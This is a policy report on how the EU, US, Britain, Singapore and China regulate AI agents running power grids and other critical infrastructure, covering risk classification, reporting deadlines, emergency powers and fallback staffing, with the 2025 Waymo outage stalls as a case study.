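Resilience can be expensive, because an operator that has to keep enough trained staff to run everything without the agent may save very little by using one. Resilience also does nothing for the people harmed by the first failure. But it doesn't depend on estimates of the agent's reliability, which is a considerable advantage while those estimates are so poor.

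### Facts and acceptable risk

Some of this dispute is factual. Researchers could measure how often an agent fails at a particular task, how many bad proposals staff catch, how quickly manual skills fade, and how many outages better forecasts or faster studies prevent. If agents did well in large, realistic tests, the agencies would have less reason to restrict them to low-risk work. If staff missed half of the bad proposals, adopters could not point to human approval as a safeguard.

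Other facts may be impossible to establish. Suppose a region now loses 1 million customer-hours of electricity a year. An agent would cut that to 700,000 but add a 1% chance each year of a blackout that causes another 20 million to be lost. The expected loss is 700,000 + 0.01 × 20,000,000 = 900,000, so customers gain on average. If the chance is 2%, the expected loss is 1.1 million and they do worse. Watching the grid wouldn't settle whether the chance is 1% or 2%, because even over 30 years the most likely number of such blackouts is zero in both cases.

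People who agreed on the 1% could still disagree about whether to allow the agent. A utility might accept it because customers gain on average, while a security agency might refuse because one regional blackout can kill people and disable other services in ways that many short interruptions do not. More testing won't resolve that disagreement. The operator probably shouldn't decide alone, since most of the harm would fall on other people.

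A regulator can make the disagreement matter less by limiting the damage an agent can do. Grid operators already prepare for the sudden loss of any one line or large power station. If the largest change an agent can make is smaller than that loss, as with the battery limited to 60 MW an hour, a healthy grid should survive the agent's mistakes even if they are more common than expected. The limit would have to apply to all agents running on the same model combined, because ten such batteries could all make the same mistake at once.

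## What do current rules require, and of whom?

Most binding rules that affect AI agents in infrastructure apply to the operator, whatever software it uses. The EU's AI Act also binds the companies that supply the AI, but its main duties for infrastructure start only in December 2027, and they may not cover an agent whose stated purpose is to save money. In the other countries discussed here, the rules specific to AI in infrastructure are mostly voluntary or require only a report.

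### When is infrastructure AI "high-risk" in the EU?

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, and an annex lists the uses that qualify. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, for infrastructure the annex covers AI that is a "safety component" in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure can endanger them. The provider determines the intended purpose. The regulation's preamble excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, efficiency or automation.

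In May, before the change, the European Commission published its non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that the draft adds a condition that the customer, the infrastructure operator, must be a "critical entity", meaning that its government has designated it under a 2022 directive on resilience. The same agent would therefore be high-risk at a designated utility but not at an undesignated one.

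The draft also requires the AI to directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. The table gives some of the draft's examples, as McCann FitzGerald summarises them.

| Infrastructure | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies in data on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown procedures | Forecasting demand to optimise the grid, where other systems handle safety |
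| Road traffic | Monitoring traffic and adjusting the lights | Analysing traffic without directly changing anything |
| Digital | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Optimising a network or predicting its load |
| Water and gas | Sensing pressure in a water system | Predicting pipeline maintenance, where independent safety systems still work |

On this reading, many of the agents in use today would escape the high-risk rules. Telecoms companies could classify most of theirs as network optimisation tools. The draft would probably also treat the grid agent described earlier as an optimisation tool because its purpose was to cut costs, even though it left a city one fault away from a blackout by buying as much cheap distant power as three lines could carry. An agent that relieves overloaded lines has a much better claim to be a safety component, even if it has the same permission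 to change power stations' output.

The second half of the definition could still cover the cost-cutting agent, because its failure could black out a city and endanger people. The draft guidelines therefore seem to conflict with the legal text, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer. Until it does, a provider has an incentive to describe its product as a way to save money.

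Human approval doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. Another law firm, Cuatrecasas, reports that the Commission classifies systems by their intended purpose, regardless of human involvement. So an agent that only advises staff on grid stability could be high-risk, while an unsupervised agent meant to cut costs is not. A test based on the agent's permissions would match the danger better, and a provider couldn't avoid it by rewording a product description.

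The EU's AI Act can class AI in vehicles, trains and aircraft as high-risk, but only a few of its articles then apply directly. The EU has to write equivalent requirements into each sector's own safety law, so a driverless taxi company in Europe will deal mainly with the authorities that approve vehicles.

### Duties of the provider and the operator

The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, document how it works, and design it to keep logs automatically and allow human oversight. The provider must also ensure suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, monitor the system after sale, and report serious incidents, including any serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. For the infrastructure uses in the annex, the provider checks compliance itself before sale, and no outside body has to confirm the result.

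The operator, which the Act calls the deployer, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. It must monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and make sure any input data it supplies is suitable. If the operator has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities.

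An operator also becomes the provider if it builds a high-risk agent for its own use, or gives a general-purpose agent a safety job that makes it high-risk. RTE's engineers, for example, built their own agent for planning studies. If RTE adapted it to protect the live grid, RTE would owe the provider's duties as well as the operator's. A utility that experiments with a general-purpose agent could take on these duties without realising it, just by changing the agent's instructions.

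A provider may not know that its product is high-risk, because an operator doesn't have to reveal that it is a critical entity. McCann FitzGerald notes that the operator can instead ask for high-risk compliance in its purchasing documents. This protects sensitive information, but the legal classification then depends on the purchasing department remembering to ask.

### The delay to December 2027

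These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. The July regulation moved the date to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the annex, which National Law Review confirms include critical infrastructure. For AI built into regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The late standards are a fair reason for delay, since a provider can't easily show that it meets an unfinished standard.

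The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. If a provider has lawfully sold or put into service one unit of a system in the EU before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. For example, a company that sells one grid agent in November 2027 could sell the same agent to ten more operators in 2030, and none of the eleven copies would have to comply. Systems that public authorities use must still comply by August 2, 2030.

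An agent seldom stays the same for three years, so the exemption depends largely on what counts as a significant change. A builder that replaces an agent's language model but keeps its tools and permissions might argue that the design is unchanged. That argument would be weak, because a new model can alter every decision the agent makes. The Commission could settle this by stating in its guidelines that a change of model normally ends the exemption.

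### The Commission's powers over models

The rules are further along for general-purpose models, which include the large language models inside many agents. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026) reports that the Commission gained power on August 2 to evaluate these models and restrict their sale. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

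The EU AI Act requires model providers to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. Providers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents and assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are large-scale harms that could spread through the economy or society. A voluntary code of practice sets out these duties in more detail. Gardhouse and colleagues found that the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse of agents, while the code requires extensive measures against it.

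These powers could be very useful if many operators depended on one model. A grid regulator can inspect ten utilities and find ten separate agents, but the Commission can examine the model they share. But its inquiry would concern the model's general abilities and risks, and would not normally establish whether an agent built on it could run a particular grid safely.

The July regulation also gives the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of many systems whose model and agent come from the same company or corporate group. National authorities still supervise some of these systems, particularly where a sector has its own supervisor, as well as operators outside the group. So the AI Office may supervise a grid agent that a large AI company builds on its own model and sells, while a national authority would supervise a near-identical agent from a small firm that licenses the same model.

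A national authority can ask the AI Office to act on a system that only the Office supervises, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. That is acceptable for a dispute about paperwork but far too slow for an agent that is misbehaving now.

### Duties that already bind European operators

Two EU directives from 2022 apply to AI agents indirectly, whether or not the agents meet the AI Act's definition of high-risk. Each member state has to write the directives into its own law, so the details vary by country.

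The Critical Entities Resilience Directive required governments to identify their critical entities by July 17, 2026. After a government notifies an operator, the operator has nine months to assess natural, accidental and human threats to its service. It must then take measures to prevent disruption, limit damage and recover. The directive does not mention AI agents, but an operator that depends on one would have trouble assessing its risks honestly without considering what happens if the agent fails. Telecoms and other digital infrastructure companies are exempt from most of these duties because another directive, NIS2, covers them.

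NIS2, which covers cybersecurity, requires operators to control access to their systems, manage weaknesses in their suppliers' products, and plan for backups and crises. The board must approve and supervise these measures. For the largest and most important operators, national law must set the maximum fine at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These duties clearly cover an agent that has passwords to a control system.

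If an intruder takes control of an agent, NIS2's cybersecurity rules apply. If the agent makes a mistake while using valid credentials and a district loses power, those rules may be of little help, but the resilience directive still applies because it covers loss of service from any cause. A power company that makes only its cybersecurity team responsible for its agents could easily miss the second kind of failure.

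### The United States: three sets of rules that barely meet

In November 2024, the Department of Homeland Security published a framework for AI in critical infrastructure. It is voluntary, and no company faces a penalty for ignoring it. The framework suggests a sensible division of responsibilities among cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and public bodies. For example, it recommends that developers test their models for dangerous abilities, and that operators monitor how AI performs and keep people involved in decisions with serious consequences.

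A month later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that none of the AI risk assessments for infrastructure sectors fully measured risk. Doing so requires estimating both how much harm an event would do and how likely it is. Without those estimates, an agency can't tell whether a chatbot that misinforms customers deserves more attention than an agent that schedules power stations. The agencies responsible for each sector had followed guidance from the Department of Homeland Security, and the GAO told the department to improve that guidance.

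Grid operators are bound by rules from NERC and FERC, and penalties for a breach can exceed $1 million a day. NERC wrote the rules without AI agents in mind, so some apply to agents less clearly than others. One standard requires operators to staff their real-time control positions with people who hold a NERC certificate, which an agent can't hold. If an agent performed the tasks of such a position alone, a regulator might conclude that the position was vacant, while the operator could argue that the certified person on shift was performing the tasks and the agent was only a tool. NERC could settle this by defining which tasks a certified person must perform personally.

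The standards already require some automation to be approved before use. Under PRC-012-2, an operator that wants to install a remedial action scheme, the fixed automation described earlier, must first send the design to its reliability coordinator, the body that oversees a wide area of the grid. The coordinator normally has four months to review it, and the operator must resolve any reliability problems before switching the scheme on.

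That process would suit an agent that relieves overloaded lines, but the agent may fall outside it because it doesn't work from predetermined conditions. The simpler and more predictable technology would then get the stricter review. Extending the standard to any software that can take corrective action on the grid on its own would close this gap. Coordinators would need new review methods, though, because they would not have a complete list of the agent's triggers and responses to check.

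The June 2026 executive order concerns AI models before their release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

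That episode gives operators a reason to have a good fallback. A utility whose agent depended on one of the withdrawn models would have lost the agent for nearly three weeks, through no fault of its own. The government's early access may reveal dangerous abilities in a model, such as skill at hacking, but it does not test how an agent built on the model would manage a power line.

The company that builds the agent has very few federal duties specific to AI between the model's release and its use on the grid. The Homeland Security framework is voluntary. NERC's standards apply to the company's customer, who has to use a contract to pass any requirements on to the company.

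### New York's twice-yearly reports

On September 17, 2026, New York's Public Service Commission voted to require the state's utilities to report twice a year on their use of AI. The requirement covers gas, water and electric utilities, according to Walton. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) reports that each utility must explain how it uses AI and what kind of model it uses, such as classical machine learning or generative AI. The first reports were due in 60 days, around November 16.

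Utilities in the state already use AI for inspections, outages and customer service. The commission's chairman, Rory Christian, said some of this work had benefited New Yorkers but that "any new tools come with risks". Officials were concerned about privacy and about models that generate false information. Dennis DiBari of the Department of Public Service, which staffs the commission, called the growing use of AI in critical infrastructure a threat that had not existed a few years earlier. National Grid, one of the largest utilities affected, said it would supply the inventory and pointed to its existing policies on customer data.

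In June 2025, before the vote, the commission opened a related proceeding on utilities' cybersecurity and released draft regulations for comment, according to Hodgson Russ' *New York Public Service Commission Takes Steps to Protect Critical Energy Infrastructure*. The AI reports could also help with that work, because each agent with a password adds an account to protect.

Arizona's regulator acted before New York's, opening an inquiry on March 24, 2026 that EEPower's *Arizona’s AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove* (2026) describes as the first of its kind at state level. The regulator wants electric, gas and larger water utilities to detail their use of AI in planning, forecasting, storm response and equipment purchases, and it planned a workshop to discuss the answers. The Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry* (2026) presents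 the inquiry partly as a way to deliver energy and water more efficiently, while New York's officials put more weight on the risks. New York also made its reports regular, so its commission will be able to see how utilities' use of AI changes.

An inventory is a good place to start, because a regulator can't set sensible limits on software it doesn't know about. But the kind of model is one of the less useful things to know. Classical machine learning can run a battery without supervision, and generative AI can do nothing more than draft letters to customers. The commission would learn more from five further answers about each system:

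- Can it send commands to equipment, and which equipment?
- Which of its actions take effect without a person's approval?
- What is the largest change it can make in an hour?
- Which company's model does it use, and which version?
- When did staff last run the service without it?

The fourth answer would reveal whether several utilities share a model, which no single utility can see.

The reports are also too infrequent to keep the commission informed of changes in agents' permissions. If a utility let an agent switch lines the day after filing, the commission might not find out for nearly six months. Requiring notice whenever an agent gains authority to act, as suggested earlier, would prevent that delay with little extra work, since few utilities have such agents today.

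### Britain, Singapore and China

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. In May 2025 its energy regulator, Ofgem, published guidance on the ethical use of AI. The guidance sets out good practice on governance, risk and staff skills but creates no new obligations. Energy companies' licences and existing safety law still apply. Regulations from 2018 require operators of essential services to manage cybersecurity risks. In November 2025 the government introduced a bill to extend such duties to data centres, many IT service companies, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. The power to designate suppliers is the most relevant to agents, because a regulator might be able to use it to impose these duties directly on an AI provider.

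Singapore has the most developed framework written specifically for agents, which IMDA released at Davos on January 22, 2026. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), a research review, found no other formal framework devoted to agents at the time. Singapore's framework covers limiting an agent's risks before use, keeping people accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users act responsibly.

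IMDA's framework is voluntary, but its method has an advantage over the EU's. IMDA judges an agent's risk partly by whether it can change data or only read it, and whether its actions are reversible. The cost-cutting grid agent would rank as risky on both counts, whatever its provider called it. European regulators could use the same approach to decide which agents to inspect first, which would not require changing the AI Act.

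China regulates infrastructure operators more tightly than most countries do, mainly through cybersecurity law. Rules from 2021 require operators of "critical information infrastructure" to assess their security every year and to prefer secure and trustworthy products. Purchases that could affect national security, which could include buying an AI agent, must go through a government review. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public, so they don't apply to a grid company that uses a model only internally.

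### One grid agent, four companies

Suppose a European grid operator, which its government has designated as critical, buys an agent that relieves overloaded lines. A small software firm built the agent, which uses a language model from a large AI company and runs on a cloud company's servers. The agent counts as high-risk, and the exemption for older systems does not apply because it went on sale in 2028. The table compares the obligations each company would have with its position under current US federal rules.

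| Company | In the EU from December 2027 | Under US federal rules in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Inform the firms that build on the model; for the most capable models, also reduce systemic risks | Voluntary early access for the government, with export controls in reserve |
| Agent builder | Manage risks, document, test, monitor after sale and report serious incidents | Voluntary framework, plus whatever the contract requires |
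| Cloud company | Keep its services secure under NIS2 | Voluntary framework, plus whatever the contract requires |
| Operator | Oversee and monitor the agent, keep logs, stop it if it presents a risk, and meet the resilience and cybersecurity duties | Meet NERC's reliability and cybersecurity standards |

The difficulty comes when something changes. Suppose the AI company updates its model, and the new version is better at most tasks but more likely to fill in a missing figure from memory. On a hot afternoon, a data feed drops out, and the agent uses a line's usual rating when the safe rating is 10% lower.

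The model provider has to keep its documentation up to date, but it doesn't have to test the update on a power grid, and it may not know that a customer has built a grid agent. The cloud company sees computers running normally. The agent builder should detect the change through its monitoring, and if the change is substantial, it has to reassess the agent's compliance before supplying the new version. The operator has to watch the agent and stop it if something seems wrong.

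The rules assign most of the responsibility to the agent builder, yet it is the smallest company in the chain and knows the least about some important facts. It can't inspect the model's training, and it doesn't run the grid. The AI Act requires a written agreement in which suppliers give it the information and technical access it needs, but a firm with 30 employees has little bargaining power with one of the world's largest AI companies. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a problem of many hands. They argue that agents worsen it by widening the gaps between what each company knows.

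The operator can close some of these gaps through its contract. It could insist on a month's notice before any change of model, the right to keep the old version while it tests the new one, and full access to the agent's logs. It should also run both versions side by side on recorded data, including incomplete data. In this example, that test would probably find the fault, because the two versions would give different ratings for the line.

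A large operator can demand these terms much more easily than a town's water company can. Regulators could help by publishing standard terms for all operators, and an AI company that wanted to sell to any of them would then have good reason to accept. Such terms would matter even more in the US, where federal rules require so little of agent builders.

### Do product rules miss what agents do later?

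In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act treats AI too much like a finished product. Its rules assume that risks are stable, as mentioned earlier, that someone can draw a clear boundary around a system at deployment, and that the law can divide responsibility neatly between companies. All three assumptions hold less well for agents, which use tools that others supply, adapt their behaviour during long tasks, and depend on several companies at once.

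The opening example is a small vending machine that Anthropic had its Claude model run in its office, choosing the stock and setting prices. The machine lost money. A later version, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better there. But when the Wall Street Journal tried the same system in its newsroom, it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

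The models date from 2025, so their mistakes are weak evidence of how often current agents fail. The difference between the two offices is more instructive. Both used the same software, but the newsroom's staff treated it differently. Anyone who approved the software based on tests in the first office would not have predicted what happened in the second. Similarly, an agent could pass its tests on one company's grid and behave badly on another with older equipment and less reliable data.

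The Act partly addresses what happens after deployment. After selling a high-risk system, the provider must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, including how it interacts with other AI systems where relevant. The system must keep logs, the operator must monitor it and report problems, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. If the provider of the overload agent followed these rules conscientiously, it would learn that the agent struggled on the second grid and would have to correct the problem.

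Gardhouse and colleagues' argument is stronger on whether these duties will work in practice. The monitoring duty applies only to high-risk systems, so it may not cover the cost-cutting agent at all. The provider also designs its own monitoring plan. The Commission was going to impose a standard template, but the July regulation removed that power. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027, three months before the duties begin. A provider could therefore fill its plan with measures that are easy to collect, such as how often the agent is online.

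Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act's measures of performance (accuracy, consistency and robustness) are a poor fit for agents. Accuracy suits a demand forecast, which staff can compare with actual demand the next day. But an agent that relieves an overload might have twenty acceptable options, and the worst choice may cause no trouble unless another line fails that afternoon. To find such mistakes, the provider would have to replay the agent's decisions in a simulator and check what would have happened after each possible fault. The Act does not clearly require these simulations, but a grid regulator could require them.

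Most of the monitoring data also goes to the provider, and the regulator sees it mainly on request or after a serious incident. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that authorities have the expertise or money to use the data well. The July regulation does call for enough permanent, technically skilled staff at the AI Office, but leaves the amount to later budgets.

The best remedy is probably to divide the task between the two kinds of law. The AI Act can require the provider to produce the records, while a grid regulator, which already knows what a bad switching decision looks like, sets the tests and reads the results. The two authorities would need a legal way to share data, which would be harder to arrange because the data would include trade secrets and details of critical equipment. This approach would not require legislators to have foreseen every way that agents might behave.

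### Can anyone score these regimes?

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the October 2026 book cited earlier, assesses how much of the "governed loop" different legal regimes cover. The loop has eight layers: source data, retrieval and context, the model, memory, the agent's reasoning, its tools, its decisions and actions, and the new data that results. This breakdown is useful because much of AI law grew out of data protection and product safety, and a regime can have detailed rules on training data but none on what happens when an agent opens a circuit breaker.

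The eight layers are not equally important. For infrastructure, a fair score would have to give much more weight to tools and actions, because rules on those two layers would limit what an agent can do to a power grid. The choice of weights could change how countries rank. With equal weights, a country that regulates only those two layers would score two out of eight, while a country that regulates only the other six would score six.

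A score based on legal text can also mislead about timing. The AI Act covers many of these layers, but its high-risk rules were still 14 months from applying in October 2026, so an operator that installed a grid agent that month gained almost no protection from them. NERC's standards don't name any of the layers, but they could already lead to a fine if the agent caused a violation.

The comparison is particularly weak on sector rules. The book's chapter on AI regulation separately discusses health, finance and legal practice, but not power, transport or telecoms. A country with modest AI laws and a strict grid regulator could therefore look worse than it is. The book acknowledges the limits of its scheme and describes the terms as its own working vocabulary, not an established classification.

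A regulator would learn more by applying local law to one realistic mistake, such as an agent opening the wrong breaker. The regulator could then work out who had to approve the agent's authority beforehand, who would have to find the cause and from whose records, and who could be fined. In the US, the answer to nearly all of these questions is likely the operator. In the EU, the agent's builder will share the burden from December 2027 if someone has classed the agent as high-risk.

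## What can a regulator do while a failure is unfolding?

A regulator can do almost nothing in the first minute of a failure. From about the first hour it can give useful orders, if someone has told it what is happening and the law lets it act that fast. Most reporting duties that might cover an AI agent allow a day or more to report, and several don't cover an agent's own mistakes. Even a quick order to switch an agent off can do harm if nobody is ready to take over its work.

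### Driverless taxis in the San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of PG&E's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025). ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025) puts the start of the outage at about 1:09 p.m. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's driverless taxis began to stop, some at intersections and some in the middle of them.

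Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and it later said they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car would sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm it was safe to go. With so many lights out, requests came faster than the assistants could answer, and the waiting cars blocked the road. Stopping to ask for help is sensible for one car, but "if you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem," as the safety researcher Philip Koopman says in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

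SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gives the fullest official account and reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Fortune put the city's fleet only in the hundreds, so the total probably includes some cars more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The taxis delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

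Waymo, not a regulator, suspended its robotaxi service on Saturday evening, hours after the power outage in San Francisco began. On Sunday evening the company announced that it was resuming service. By Tuesday a California regulator was looking into the stalls, according to Republic World's *California Examines Incidents of Stalled Waymo Robotaxis After San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Within days Waymo published its explanation and promised to give the cars information about power cuts so that they would pause less at dark traffic lights.

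At a city hearing on March 2, 2026, Waymo apologised and described changes to its driving software, more training for the staff who answer its emergency hotline, and a system for dealing with urgent problems first. It would not tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it had for each car, or when it would have more capacity. Ten weeks after the failure, city officials still lacked facts they had needed on the night. They also could not have suspended the service, because state agencies issue the permits.

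Before California approved Waymo's commercial service in August 2023, city officials had already documented dozens of cases of driverless cars stopping and blocking traffic. The state could have asked for a test in which many cars requested help at once. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds a reason to run one now: the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks. In an earthquake, cars might be unable to reach remote staff at all.

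### The first minute, hour, day and week

Suppose an agent that relieves overloaded power lines opens the wrong breakers one evening, and 200,000 customers lose power.

In the first minute, the regulator doesn't know that anything has happened. Protective equipment and control-room staff have to respond without it. On the US grid, the reliability coordinator, which oversees a wide area, can also phone the operator with an instruction. The operator must follow it unless doing so would be unsafe, damage equipment or break the law. The coordinator is the nearest thing the grid has to a real-time authority, but it isn't a government regulator.

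Within the first hour, the regulator hears from the operator or sees the news. The US Energy Department gives grid companies one hour to report the most serious disturbances, including an uncontrolled loss of at least 300 megawatts of demand for 15 minutes or more. The operator can report the size of the failure but may not yet know the cause. The most useful thing the regulator can do is ask which agents could have acted on the equipment, which model each one uses, and whether staff have switched any of the agents off. With the answers, the regulator can tell the operator which records to save and work out which other operators to warn.

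A European operator should have sent its early warnings by the end of the first day. If the authority suspects an intruder, NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, lets the authority give the most important operators binding instructions for dealing with the incident. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) also lets the EU's AI Office order a company to keep its data and give access to an AI system, but only for systems the Office supervises, mainly those whose agent and model come from the same company.

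Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a national authority that receives a serious-incident report will have seven days to take appropriate measures. If it evaluates the agent and finds a breach, it can order a correction, a withdrawal or a recall, and the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the company up to 15 working days to comply. By then electricity will probably have been back for weeks, so these powers mainly help prevent the next blackout. Some countries may be slower still, because only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their AI Act authorities by June 2026, according to the trade outlet Forkast.

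### Reporting deadlines

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Provider of a high-risk system | Immediately, and within 2 days | Starts December 2, 2027 for the infrastructure uses the Act lists |
| NIS2 | Operator | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later | In force through national laws |
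| EU Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Operator designated as critical | 24 hours | In force through national laws |
| CIRCIA, the US cyber-incident reporting law | Infrastructure companies the rule covers | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | Final rule awaiting White House approval |
| US Energy Department emergency form | Grid companies | 1 hour for the most serious disturbances | In force |
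| US crash-reporting order for automated vehicles | Manufacturers and fleet companies | 5 days for serious crashes, monthly for minor ones | As amended in June 2025 |

The European Commission's *Article 73*, part of the AI Act's official text, sets the two-day limit. It also allows ten days after a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. A provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The Commission has a separate reporting template for the most capable general-purpose models. Under that template, providers also have two days to report infrastructure disruption and are asked to send updates every four weeks, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

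The AI Act may produce very few reports about infrastructure. A disruption has to be irreversible to qualify, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives examples such as a disabled substation that would take years to replace. Spain and Portugal had power back within 16 hours of their blackout, so even a blackout on that scale might not qualify.

Under the Act, providers who already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws need to report only violations of fundamental rights. The Commission's draft applies this exemption to all the infrastructure uses on the high-risk list, because NIS2 and the resilience directive cover the same sectors. On that reading, a provider would have to report under the Act an agent that systematically cut off poor districts, which is one of the draft's examples, but not an agent that blacked out the whole city by mistake.

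This reading is hard to reconcile with the Act, which exempts providers with equivalent reporting duties. NIS2 and the resilience directive mainly bind the operator, and the small firm that built the agent may have no such duty. The operator would still report the blackout to its own authorities, but the AI regulator would hear of it only if those authorities passed the report on. The Commission could fix this in the final guidance by limiting the exemption to providers that actually report elsewhere.

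US reporting has different gaps. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final CIRCIA rule went to the White House on October 1, a year after Congress's deadline. Until it takes effect, CISA's general reporting duty covers only federal civilian agencies. NERC's standards separately give grid companies one hour to report a cyberattack that compromises their most important systems.

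In November CISA introduced a more detailed form, with categories for malware, social engineering, hacking and insiders. These suit a cybersecurity form, but they don't cover an agent that uses its own valid password to open the wrong breaker. The crash order has a similar gap. A taxi that stops in front of a fire engine without touching it hasn't crashed, so the order didn't cover the worst of what happened in San Francisco.

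More reporting rules would not necessarily help. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* points out that a single cyber incident at a US utility can already require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. During a blackout, the people who fill in those forms may be the ones who understand the problem best. A single short notice, sent to every agency within an hour, would be more useful. It could list the services that are down, any AI agent that might be involved, the model it uses, and a person to call.

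### Emergency powers that already exist

Aviation regulators can issue an emergency airworthiness directive when they find an unsafe condition in one aircraft that is likely to exist in others of the same type. They don't have to show that anyone broke a rule. On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 suddenly pitched down in flight. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer. On November 28, the EU's aviation safety agency ordered airlines to fix the affected aircraft by the end of the next day or stop flying them. Airbus said about 6,000 aircraft might be affected. Most could be fixed in a few hours by reinstalling an earlier version of the software. By December 1, fewer than 100 still needed the fix.

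The US energy secretary has a comparable power over electricity. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the secretary can order companies to generate or deliver power in an emergency, such as one caused by a sudden rise in demand or a shortage, without notice or a hearing. On December 24, 2022, during a severe winter storm, the eastern grid operator PJM asked for such an order and got it the same day. The order allowed power stations to run at full output even if they exceeded their pollution limits.

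California's Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend a driverless-car permit immediately if it finds that the vehicles are unsafe for the public or that the company misrepresented their safety. It used this power against Cruise on October 24, 2023. Three weeks earlier, another car had thrown a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. The department said Cruise had not at first shown it video of the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. In 2024 the company admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash.

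All three orders took effect within about a day, but regulators took 29 days to issue the Airbus order and 22 to issue the Cruise order. Finding out what had gone wrong took most of that time. The PJM order came faster because the grid operator already knew what it needed and asked for it.

None of these powers clearly covers a faulty grid agent. The energy secretary can order a power station to run, but the law doesn't mention control software. A newer US power over "grid security emergencies" covers deliberate attacks and solar storms, so an agent's mistake would not trigger it. In June the US government forced two AI models out of service, but it used export controls, which Congress did not design for power failures.

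The airworthiness directive is the best model for agents because it applies to every copy of a faulty product at once and doesn't require proof of a violation. To issue a similar order, a grid regulator would need to know who has copies of the faulty agent. Aviation authorities keep a register of aircraft, but few regulators have a list of the agents that can act on a grid. The order should also expire after a few days unless the regulator renews it, since the first diagnosis will often be wrong.

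### Who takes over when the agent stops?

A relay or a lift can usually stop safely because nobody has to do its job for the next hour, but a power grid still needs someone to balance it after its agent stops. An order to stop an agent is therefore safe only if there are enough staff to take over, they have practised recently, and the system has enough spare capacity to run in a simpler way.

Waymo's fallback in San Francisco was its remote assistants and the crews who collected stranded cars. It had enough of them for an ordinary day. Suspending the service stopped new rides but didn't move the cars already stopped in the road.

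A regulator can create the same staff shortage by stopping many agents at once. Suppose ten operators use the same agent, each needs four extra people to run a night shift without it, and the region has 15 trained people to spare, enough to cover three operators. If the regulator stops all ten agents at 6 p.m., seven control rooms will be short of staff during the evening peak. It would do better to stop three now, restrict the other seven, and stop those as more staff come in.

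The decision also depends on how likely the agent is to be at fault. Suppose that a faulty agent, if left running, would cause 500,000 customer-hours of outages. Stopping it would prevent those outages but cause 50,000 customer-hours of others, because the staff can't run the grid as well by hand. The regulator should prefer stopping the agent to doing nothing if the chance of a fault is above 50,000 / 500,000, or 10%.

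Now suppose the regulator could instead restrict the agent to small changes, which would prevent 80% of the harm and cost only 10,000 customer-hours. With a probability *p* that the agent is faulty, the expected losses are:

- 500,000 × *p* if the regulator does nothing
- 100,000 × *p* + 10,000 if it restricts the agent
- 50,000 if it stops the agent

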